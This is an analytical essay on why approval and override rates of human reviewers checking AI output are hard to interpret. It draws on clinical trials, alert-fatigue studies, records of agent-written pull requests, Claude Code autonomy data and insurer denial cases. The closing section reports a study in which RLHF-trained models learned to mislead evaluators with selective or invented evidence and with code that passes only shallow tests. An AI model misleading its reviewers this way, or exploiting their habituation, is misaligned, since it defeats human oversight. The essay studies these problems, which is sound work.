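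Careful inspection doesn't necessarily stop reviewers from accepting a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then read an AI answer with its cited sources and judged whether each source supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, and physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer.

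In those cases the physicians had looked at the evidence but didn't find the error, so the second step failed. They had also committed to their own answer beforehand, which most review systems don't require. However, Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the support at random, and physicians may have been more inclined to see support where they already doubted themselves.

The form of the advice also affects how often reviewers repeat its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to different versions of GPT-4's advice or to none. Radiologists shown a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model in about 25% to 31% of the cases it got wrong. Those shown a ranked list of five diagnoses matched a wrong first choice 63% to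 80% of the time. Each version was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, and not always the same ones, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

A reviewer who agrees with a wrong AI answer isn't always showing automation bias, because they might have made a mistake anyway. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, a 2026 trial, compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and only 12 went from right to wrong. The catch rate was low mainly because the cases were hard for people as well as for the model, as in Ghanem's covariance.

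These trials are good evidence that wrong advice can pull competent people away from right answers, but they are a poor guide to the catch rate in everyday work. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, half the recommendations given to the error group were wrong. In a system where 5% are wrong, reviewers have less reason to be suspicious and might catch fewer errors. On the other hand, written cases put no patient at risk, so participants may check less carefully than they would in practice.

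A reviewer's state can also improve while the model stays the same. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. Part of that gain may come from the information in the ratings rather than from closer attention.

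### Clinicians who override alerts

Prescribing software produces a different kind of review record, in which the item reviewed is a warning that two drugs may interact or that a patient may be allergic. The doctor accepts or overrides each warning. Overriding an irrelevant warning counts as catching an error, and overriding a useful one counts as a false rejection.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction warnings. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes a study at two academic medical centres, where the override rate for allergy warnings rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Many writers blame *alert fatigue*, a decline in responsiveness to a type of alert after repeated exposure to it, but poor warnings could also explain the high rates. The first paper describes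 a hospital where each admission triggered an average of 48 alerts. A later review judged 92% of the alerts clinically insignificant, so a doctor there with perfect judgement would have overridden that share.

The hospital redesigned the system, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. Removing insignificant alerts could account for a large rise in the acceptance rate even if doctors were just as fatigued. Before the redesign, about four of 48 alerts were significant. If the redesign removed only insignificant ones, 12 remained, including the same four. A doctor who accepted all the significant alerts and no others would go from accepting 8% to accepting about a third, without paying any more attention.

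Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used health records to test two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is overload, from the amount and complexity of the work and the effort of sorting informative alerts from uninformative ones. The other is desensitisation, from seeing the same alert repeatedly. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* credits Ancker and colleagues with finding that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a patient encounter produced more of them. This pattern alone doesn't show whether fatigue or poor alert quality is responsible, since encounters with many alerts may also have more alerts that are useless. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than ten, but *Integrating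 clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cautions that the study relied partly on self-reports from a single point in time.

Experts have to judge the alert and the doctor's response separately, as *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* sets out to do, to tell whether overrides come from poor alerts or from a change in the doctors. If doctors override useful alerts more often as alerts repeat, while the quality of the alerts holds steady, the doctors' behaviour has changed. The software is at fault if nearly all the overridden alerts are useless, whatever the override rate.

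Poor model output can also change how reviewers behave. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined a language model's advice to clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya, with a panel of experienced local physicians judging the cases. A minority of the advice was poor. Clinicians said this advice made them lose confidence in the tool, and they ignored many recommendations that would have helped. Their overrides therefore depended partly on earlier advice. Even if the developers fixed the model, the override rate might stay high until clinicians had seen enough good advice to trust it again.

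## Rising approval with experience: habituation or warranted trust

People tend to approve more of an AI agent's work after reviewing it for a few months. They may be *habituated*, meaning repetition has reduced their scrutiny, whether or not the work has improved. Or they may have *warranted trust*, meaning they check less because they have evidence that the work has improved or was good all along. The approval rate rises in both cases, but a habituated reviewer will probably keep approving if the model gets worse.

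Yu and colleagues tried to distinguish habituation from warranted trust using the AIDev records of agent-written pull requests, and concluded that habituation better explained the rise in approval. Their data are fairly convincing evidence that individual reviewers became more approving, but much weaker evidence of why.

### Four hundred reviewers of agent code

The study's 400 repeat reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months. Half of the reviewers did 17 reviews or fewer, and 52 did 50 or more. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late half, and found that approvals rose from 30.1% of verdicts in the early half to 36.8% in the late half.

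They also divided each person's reviews into tenths, which gives a wider gap because it compares the very first reviews with the very last:

| Measure | Early | Late | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Requests for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comment-only reviews | 60.9% | 52.0% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on lines of code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
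| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenth |
| Median delay before review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Early and late half |

Since the study compares each reviewer with themselves over time, the rise can't come from lenient people replacing strict ones. It is also very unlikely to be due to chance. Among the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

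The main evidence for habituation is that comments fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate was stable wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. They interpret the longer delays as a sign of a growing backlog, in which pull requests get less active attention.

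Better code would also produce fewer comments, even from a reviewer who reads every line. The AIDev records don't cover code quality, so they can't rule this out.

The fall in comments also isn't independent of the rise in approvals. Suppose approving reviews never contain line comments and all other reviews contain 1.4 on average. The change in verdicts alone would then reduce the average from 1.01 comments per review to 0.81, nearly the whole decline. The true effect is probably smaller because some approvals include comments, but Yu and colleagues don't report comments separately by verdict. This dependence may also partly explain the strong correlation between approving more and commenting less.

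Reviewers also comment less on code that shows no trace of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations with prominent open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% on those without. Some of the second group was probably AI-written as well, since AI use doesn't always leave a trace. Regular contributors were also submitting more code, with a median increase of 183%. Reviewers with that much more to read might comment less per line, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

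### What the controls rule out

Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of reviewers' experience from that of calendar time. If the agents had been improving steadily, the date of a review should predict approval. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a regression predicting approval from the number of reviews the person had already done and the date. The coefficient for experience was positive for 65% of reviewers and averaged 0.11, while the coefficient for the date averaged close to zero.

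For any one reviewer, though, experience and the date always increase together, and 17 reviews are very few to separate their effects. Experience can also improve the code. A developer who has used an agent for two months may write clearer instructions and know which jobs to give it, so the pull requests are better even if the agent is the same. The regression would show this as an effect of experience, even if the developer reviewed the code as carefully as before.

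Pull request size stayed flat, so the agents weren't just submitting smaller changes. But size is a poor guide to whether a change will be accepted. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, examined 7,156 pull requests from the same AIDev collection and found much larger differences between types of task. Maintainers merged 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements.

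Easier types of task probably don't explain the rise in approval for GitHub Copilot and Devin, which helps Yu and colleagues' case. New features grew as a share of both agents' work, by 8.1 and 9.8 percentage points respectively. Maintainers accept features less often than most other common tasks, so this shift should have lowered approval.

Yu and colleagues found the largest rise in approval among Copilot's reviewers, 9.1 points, compared with 3.8 for Devin's. But Pinna and colleagues found that maintainers merged a stable share of Copilot pull requests over 11 weeks, while Devin's share rose by 0.77 points a week over 32 weeks. Better code and laxer review should both increase merges, so neither explains Copilot's stable merge rate well. New, stricter reviewers may have held the overall rate down while experienced ones relaxed.

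Reviewers may also have needed fewer rounds to reach the same decision. Copilot pull requests received 4.94 reviews each on average, compared with 1.39 for OpenAI Codex. If a pull request is approved after four rounds of comments, 20% of its reviews are approvals, and the share rises to 25% if it is approved after three. Reviews would take fewer rounds if agents responded better to feedback, but also if reviewers gave up asking for improvements.

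*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merge rates across agents fluctuated between development quarters rather than rising steadily, with a peak of 68.2% in the third. This is some evidence against steady improvement in the code, but it is weak because merging is also a reviewer's decision.

Another control used the 108 people who had reviewed more than one agent. Their approval rate rose by 9.4 points for Codex, 9.8 for Copilot and 8.7 for Devin. Yu and colleagues read this as a change in the reviewers, since improvement in a single agent should have raised approval mainly for that agent. Approval fell by 10.3 points for Cursor, but that figure is based on only ten reviewer-agent pairs.

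These numbers are too small to support much. The other three agents have 65 such combinations between them, some with as few as five reviews. If the combinations are evenly divided and the shifts vary as much as they do in the full sample, each average has a margin of error of at least ten points, so the similarity could easily be due to chance. Yu and colleagues call this control underpowered, since only one or two combinations allow a direct comparison within the same person. The agents could also have improved together, because all four received updates during 2025.

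The last control compares agent code with human code. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of 6,618 human-written pull requests in the same repositories. In January 2025, approvals made up 30.7% of reviews of agent code and 37.8% of reviews of human code. By June, the human figure had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the agent figure, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

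The comparison with human code makes general leniency unlikely, but it doesn't favour habituation over warranted trust. If the agents improved and human contributors didn't, approval should rise for agents only. The comparison between agents suggests that the reviewers changed, while the comparison with human code fits a change in the agents at least as well. Both results would fit if reviewers had relaxed about agents in general, or if several agents had improved in the same months.

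The human comparison also has timing problems. In Pinna and colleagues' sample, Devin was the only agent in January, and Codex and Copilot first appeared in mid-May, so the early and late figures for "agents" cover different products. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) dates the 6,618 human pull requests to January through June. The 207 human reviews in July, of which only 22.2% were approvals, must therefore be of older pull requests that were still open, which were probably more contentious.

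### Why a rational reviewer also inspects less

Yu and colleagues' argument holds only if justified trust doesn't change how carefully reviewers inspect output. But inspection takes time and effort, and a reviewer who believes errors are rare has less to gain from looking for them.

Suppose inspecting a pull request takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an error that escapes costs 60 minutes more to fix than one caught in review. If the reviewer believes that a share e of pull requests contains an error, inspecting one saves 0.8 × e × 60 minutes on average. This is worth the 5 minutes only if

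e > 5 / (0.8 × 60) ≈ 10.4%

A reviewer who believes the error rate is 15% can expect an inspection to save 7.2 minutes, which makes it worth doing. If good evidence lowers that belief to 8%, the expected saving falls to 3.8 minutes, which is too little to justify inspecting. The reviewer should then stop inspecting, and will write fewer comments and approve more as a result.

Under this model, a reviewer can be right to let more errors through after the agent improves. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 pull requests are risky, with a 20% error rate, and the other 600 are routine, with a 4% error rate. A reviewer who knows this inspects only the risky ones. If both error rates then halve, to 10% and 2%, the reviewer inspects nothing.

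| Per 1,000 pull requests | Before | After the error rates halve |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with errors | 104 | 52 |
| Inspections | 400 | 0 |
| Errors caught | 64 | 0 |
| Escaped errors | 40 | 52 |
| Minutes spent on inspections and escaped errors | 4,400 | 3,120 |

If the reviewer makes no needless objections, the approval rate rises from 93.6% to 100%. Comments disappear and escaped errors increase by 30%, but the total time falls by more than a quarter. Continuing to inspect the risky pull requests would have taken slightly longer, 3,200 minutes. The log would look like rubber-stamping, even though the agent improved and the reviewer responded sensibly.

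*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a more general version of this choice, in which a worker decides whether to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. In this model, too, the benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate. Workers reduce oversight without any bias or misjudgement, and the change can be abrupt, because a small difference in ability can determine whether someone checks the AI's work or passes it on unchecked.

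But a reviewer's rational choice may be bad for the organisation. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative example, the institution has nearly twice as much at stake in a correct result as the worker does. If a missed error in the example above wastes 600 minutes of the company's time, only 60 of them the reviewer's, the company would want an inspection whenever the error rate exceeds about 1%, but the reviewer would stop inspecting once it fell below 10.4%.

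Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people checking AI output rises sharply as errors become rarer, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. They therefore see an advantage in AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, since people then know where to check.

More cautious reviewers need more evidence before relaxing. A reviewer who starts out treating every error rate as equally likely would expect the rate to be below 10.4% after 11 inspections that found no errors, but would need 35 such inspections to be 95% confident of it. The median in Yu and colleagues' study was 17 reviews, so many reviewers could have met the first standard but not the second if their inspections had found no errors. Their frequent requests for changes suggest that many inspections did find errors.

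This shows that both explanations predict declining inspection, so fewer comments can't distinguish between them, even if fewer comments did mean less inspection. It doesn't show that the 400 reviewers were rational. A growing backlog also fits the model, because a busy reviewer gives up more by spending five minutes on an inspection.

### Experienced users of Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new Claude Code users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The more frequent interruptions make the rise in automatic approval look less like a simple loss of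 scrutiny.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users still oversee the agent, but in an approval log they would seem to have stopped reviewing.

This reading is plausible, but the higher interruption rate is weaker evidence for it than it seems. A user who approves each action can reject a bad command at the prompt, while a user who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people objected to fewer actions overall. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action.

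Not every interruption means the user caught an error. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to provide missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements.

The comparison may partly reflect which users stay. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study had averaged about five a day. These are unusually heavy users, and they may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run. Yu and colleagues' design is stronger on this point because it follows the same people over time.

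Anthropic's data on long turns hint that trust does not depend only on the model's capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas a rise driven only by capability should have jumped with each one. Users may have been slow to notice what new models could do, or may have been growing comfortable regardless of the model. Turn length then fell somewhat from mid-January, as the number of users doubled, so a change in who was using the product could also affect this measure.

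The auto-approval figures no longer mean what they did, because auto mode is now the default on several of Anthropic's plans. A new user who never sees an approval prompt may not have changed any settings.

### Telling habituation from warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust as warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing what the model can do would change how much people trust it. Trust based on a polished interface is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. Likewise, a habituated reviewer may be approving excellent code, and nobody will notice the problem until the code gets worse.

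To distinguish habituation from warranted trust, a team could replace the model, tell reviewers that the new one has no track record, and keep the approval screen the same. Reviewers with warranted trust should inspect more until they have evidence about the new model, while habituated reviewers may carry on as before. The team could also keep the model and redesign the screen. Reviewers with warranted trust would have no reason to change how they review, but the unfamiliar screen might make habituated reviewers inspect more closely for a while.

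Scrutiny should also return after an error, but how much depends on what the reviewer had already seen. In the cost model, suppose the reviewer who began with no idea of the error rate finds nothing in 11 inspections, then finds an error in the twelfth. The expected error rate rises to about 18%, and inspection becomes worthwhile again. After 100 clean inspections, one error raises it to only about 2.4%, and the reviewer can reasonably continue without inspecting. So a reviewer who doesn't resume inspecting after one error isn't necessarily habituated, and sudden care isn't proof of warranted trust, since any shock can restore attention for a time.

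Where the extra scrutiny goes is more informative. A reviewer who learns that an agent mishandled a database change has good reason to check that agent's database changes more closely, and much less reason to check another agent's documentation. The clinicians in Kenya who ignored useful recommendations after receiving some poor ones were responding to real evidence, but they applied it too broadly.

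Another test is to compare reviewers who have seen the same number of items but different numbers of errors. If trust is warranted, those who have seen more errors should inspect more. If repetition alone explains the decline, they should all inspect about equally. Yu and colleagues measured experience only as a count of reviews, so their analysis can't distinguish the two explanations.

Scrutiny should also stay high where mistakes do more damage. If an error that gets past review takes up 600 minutes in payment code and 60 in documentation, the same reviewer should inspect payment code at any error rate above about 1% and documentation only above 10.4%. As an agent improves, the reviewer should stop inspecting documentation long before payment code. Habituation would reduce inspection of both, and would do so faster for whichever the reviewer sees more often.

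The evidence is mixed on whether people focus their review where it matters most. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic, which suggests that they save their attention for decisions that shape a whole task. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure errors caught. In traffic from Anthropic's other customers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If people were concentrating on difficult work, the figure would be higher for complex tasks. But approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and complex tasks aren't always the risky ones.

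In Anthropic's test with planted commands, paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks more like habituation, because the danger was plain, reading a command takes seconds, and the harm could be severe. But the testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so a wrong approval would have had little effect on them, and even a rational reviewer might have stopped reading.

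## Changes in cases, staffing, incentives and presentation

An approval rate can change even if the model's accuracy and each reviewer's attentiveness stay the same. Different items may reach review, different people may review them, managers may start to penalise disagreement, or a new screen may make it easier to approve than to object.

### Case mix and Simpson's paradox

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 items a month, half of them easy and half hard. Reviewers approve 95% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones. The team then lets 400 easy items bypass review. In the same month, a new version of the model makes fewer mistakes on hard items, and approval of those rises to 65%.

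| | Reviewed before | Approved before | Reviewed after | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 500 | 475 (95%) | 100 | 95 (95%) |
| Hard items | 500 | 300 (60%) | 500 | 325 (65%) |
| All items | 1,000 | 775 (77.5%) | 600 | 420 (70%) |

Overall approval fell by 7.5 points even though the model improved, because hard items went from half of the queue to five sixths of it. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Even if approval of easy items had also risen, to 96%, the overall rate would still have dropped to about 70%. To keep the overall rate unchanged with the new mix, approval of hard items would have had to reach 74%.

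The team could defend two other figures for the same month. The approval rate would have been 80% if the team had kept reviewing everything, and this is the fairest figure for comparing the two versions of the model. If the team counts the 400 bypassed items as accepted, the rate is 82%. This makes the system look better than it should, because reviewers used to object to 5% of easy items and would probably have objected to about 20 of these.

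Companies change what reaches human reviewers, sometimes by a lot. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reports research from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford on one mid-size company. As AI-written pull requests increased there, the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while automated AI reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The human approval rate would tend to fall if people kept the riskier changes for themselves, as in the example, but it could rise if they skipped the changes that were longest and hardest to read.

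A steady rate can also hide a change in what gets reviewed. American insurers use prior authorisation, which requires doctors to get the insurer's approval before treatment. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how three insurers used it for post-acute care, such as rehabilitation after a hospital stay. CVS's denial rate for this care stayed fairly stable between 2019 and 2022, but the number of requests that needed authorisation grew by 57.5% while enrolment grew by roughly 40%. At a constant denial rate, that means about 12% more denials per member.

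Reviewers may also treat some kinds of output differently from others. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. A software update that produced more extreme scores could therefore change how often scores swayed decisions, even if caseworkers responded to any given score as they had before.

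Splitting the rate by difficulty solves the problem only if the reviewed items within the "easy" and "hard" groups stay about as difficult as before. If the team later lets the simplest hard items bypass review too, approval of hard items will fall for the same reason the overall rate did. Statistical adjustment for case mix has the same limit, because it can only use recorded features of each item.

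### Lenient reviewers in place of strict ones

The same reversal happens when the mix of reviewers changes. Suppose a strict reviewer approves 60% of items and a lenient one approves 90%. The strict reviewer handles 700 of the month's 1,000 items, so overall approval is 69%. Then the strict reviewer moves to another project and keeps only 200 items, and the model gets worse. Both reviewers notice, and their approval rates each fall five points, to 55% and 85%. Overall approval still rises to 79%.

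A separate rate for each reviewer would reveal the decline here if both see similar items, but often they don't. A team may send its most delicate code to its most demanding engineer, whose low approval rate then reflects the kind of code as well as the engineer's standards. If that engineer leaves and a lenient colleague takes over the delicate code, the colleague's approval rate may fall even though nobody's reviewing habits have changed.

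### The dispute over parole rulings

The effect of case order can also be mistaken for a change in the person deciding the cases. The best-known dispute about this concerns parole decisions and involves no AI. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, by eight experienced judges on Israeli parole boards. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, and the share fell gradually to nearly zero before returning to about 65% after the break.

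Danziger and colleagues interpreted this as mental fatigue. Refusing a request keeps things as they are and seemed to take less effort. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, while favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes and had written verdicts almost twice as long. The number of earlier decisions in a session predicted refusals better than the minutes elapsed, which hints that making decisions, rather than time passing, tired the judges, though the two measures were closely correlated. The study did not measure fatigue directly.

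The fatigue explanation depends on strong and weak cases being spread evenly over each session. Danziger and colleagues had good reasons to think they were. The order of cases mostly depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they couldn't follow the proceedings. The judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. The pattern also persisted after the researchers controlled for severity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonments and whether a rehabilitation programme was available.

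The parole study did not control for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Two court researchers, Keren Weinshall-Margel in Israel and John Shapard in the United States, argued in a published letter that the pattern it found had mundane causes, as Priceonomics recounts. They said the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In their data, these prisoners made up about a third of cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers.

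This is a serious flaw in the case for random order, but it seems too small to account for the whole pattern. Even if every session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, those rates would produce a fall of 20 points, from 35% to 15%. The observed fall was about 65 points.

Time planning might explain more of it. Suppose six minutes remain before lunch, and the judge can roughly guess which cases will be long. A case heading for a grant would take seven minutes and one heading for a refusal five, so the judge hears the short one and leaves the long one until after the break. The last rulings before lunch are then mostly refusals and the first afterwards are more often grants, even if the judge decides every case on its merits. Andreas Glöckner simulated such a judge in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) and got an order effect of similar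 size with very little planning ahead.

The simulation shows that planning could produce the pattern, but it doesn't show that these judges planned. It assumes that judges have some idea of how long the next case will take, whereas Danziger and colleagues reported that judges learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. Their analysis shows convincingly that rulings varied with a case's position in the session, but it is still unclear whether tiredness caused the variation.

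Software review queues are more exposed to this problem than the parole boards were, because reviewers can often see what is waiting and choose what to open. If a bookkeeper clears the simple invoices before lunch and leaves the awkward ones for the afternoon, her approval rate will fall over the day even if her attention doesn't change. If she does the awkward ones first, her rate will rise, and an analyst might mistake the rise for a sign of fatigue.

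### Pressure to agree

A reviewer may inspect an item, see that it is wrong and approve it anyway, because objecting would cost her time or get her into trouble. The catch rate from the earlier two-step account then needs a third factor:

s = chance of inspecting a wrong item × chance that the inspection reveals the error × chance that the reviewer then objects

If a caseworker checks every item and notices 80% of errors but dares to object to only a quarter of those, her catch rate is 20%. Her log could look like the log of someone who barely reads the items, but neither training nor more time would help her much.

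The best-documented case of this kind of pressure is naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages post-acute care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US public health insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in rehabilitation. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) summarises an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later within 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm.

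The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* says UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. It also says the 1% target applied overall and that employees risked being fired if they missed it. Suppose a case manager has 100 patients, each with a projected stay of 20 days. A 1% target on the total allows her 20 extra days, enough to give one more day to one patient in five. If she meets the target, actual stays will closely match the projections whether or not the projections are any good.

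Critics have used appeals as an outside check on such decisions. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that the nH Predict algorithm has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the complaint. Patients with a strong case are presumably more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be applied to those who didn't. No court has yet ruled on the algorithm's accuracy.

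*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), has better data on a related decision, whether to approve admission to a skilled nursing facility. In June 2024, naviHealth denied 14% of these requests, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of all denials and won 95% of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 17% of all denials. If the reversals were right, at least about 17% of the denials were wrong, but the data are consistent with almost any higher share.

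Appeals against naviHealth's denials succeeded 97% of the time, close to the average, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to naviHealth. Its higher denial rate could also partly reflect the mix of cases it handled, since insurers and contractors denied 40% of requests from nursing home residents and 11% of all others. HHS OIG didn't test the algorithm.

UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, more than doubled its denial rate for post-acute care, from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found committee minutes about a model that had sped up reviews and increased denials in early tests. According to the minutes, the increase came from evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the software helped people catch more unjustified requests. The subcommittee's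 majority staff thought insurers were targeting expensive care to raise profits. Both explanations fit the rise in denials, and only an independent clinical review of the additional denials could decide between them.

Instructions to reviewers may change a rate even without new software. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the high cost of these hospitals and taught reviewers how to explain denials. The subcommittee had no evidence of how much Humana used automation to deny requests. Part of the increase may have been a return to normal, because Humana had relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic.

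From 2014 to 2019, a scoring system in Poland sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks at public job centres could accept or change the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics in which clerks overrode just under 1% of results. A later count put corrections below 4%.

In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, even though a vendor could present a 99% acceptance rate as proof of an excellent model. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail, and they feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned a decision. Practice varied with office culture. In many places the computer's result was final, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment.

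Some clerks also changed the answers they entered until the computer recommended the profile they wanted, which the records would show as an accepted recommendation. If clerks disagreed with 10% of all profiles, they might change the answers for 6%, give in on 3% and openly override 1%. The override rate would then be 1%, although clerks would have got the profile they thought right in 7 of every 10 disputed cases. A low override rate therefore doesn't show that staff passively accepted the computer's recommendations.

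*How Context Matters*, a study of the same Polish system, argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. It found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how clerks supervised the algorithm. The right remedy depends on these circumstances, since a warning about automation bias won't do much for a clerk who already distrusts the score but has a queue of people waiting.

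### Defaults and pre-filled fields

The Polish software required a justification only when the clerk departed from the recommended profile, so objecting took more work than agreeing. Suppose correcting a wrong item saves 20 minutes of later work, and the objection form takes two minutes to fill in. Objecting is then worthwhile whenever the item is more than 10% likely to be wrong (2/20). If a redesigned form takes ten minutes, objecting is worthwhile only when the item is more than 50% likely to be wrong (10/20). Overrides will fall, even though the reviewer inspects items as carefully as before and is just as good at spotting errors.

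People may also rely more on defaults as they tire. Danziger and colleagues cite research in which German car buyers accepted the manufacturer's default option more often later in a long series of choices, particularly after choosing among many alternatives. The default was refusal in the parole cases but is approval on most AI review screens, so the same tendency would raise the approval rate towards the end of a session.

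Pre-filling a field changes what the agreement rate measures. Suppose the model and a bookkeeper each pick the right account for 90% of invoices, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she fills in a blank field, her choice will match the model's about 81% of the time, or slightly more if they sometimes make the same mistake. This rate measures how often two independent judgements coincide. If the field already contains the model's answer, the rate could be anywhere up to 100%, because it measures how often she leaves that answer unchanged. A company that switches from blank to pre-filled fields can therefore expect agreement to jump on the day of the change.

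Recruitment platforms have a similar difficulty with click and application rates, which they often use to judge how well their software matches people to jobs. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that these rates reflect a mixture of what the platform displayed, what people wanted, whether they were qualified and how the interface presented the options.

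### Output that persuades without being more correct

The model's output is part of the presentation. Developers often train language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or a system trained on their judgements, rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. An answer can earn a high rating because it is right or because it looks right to someone without the time to check.

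In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems, then compared the verdicts with known correct answers. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The paper reports that the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tried but failed on others.

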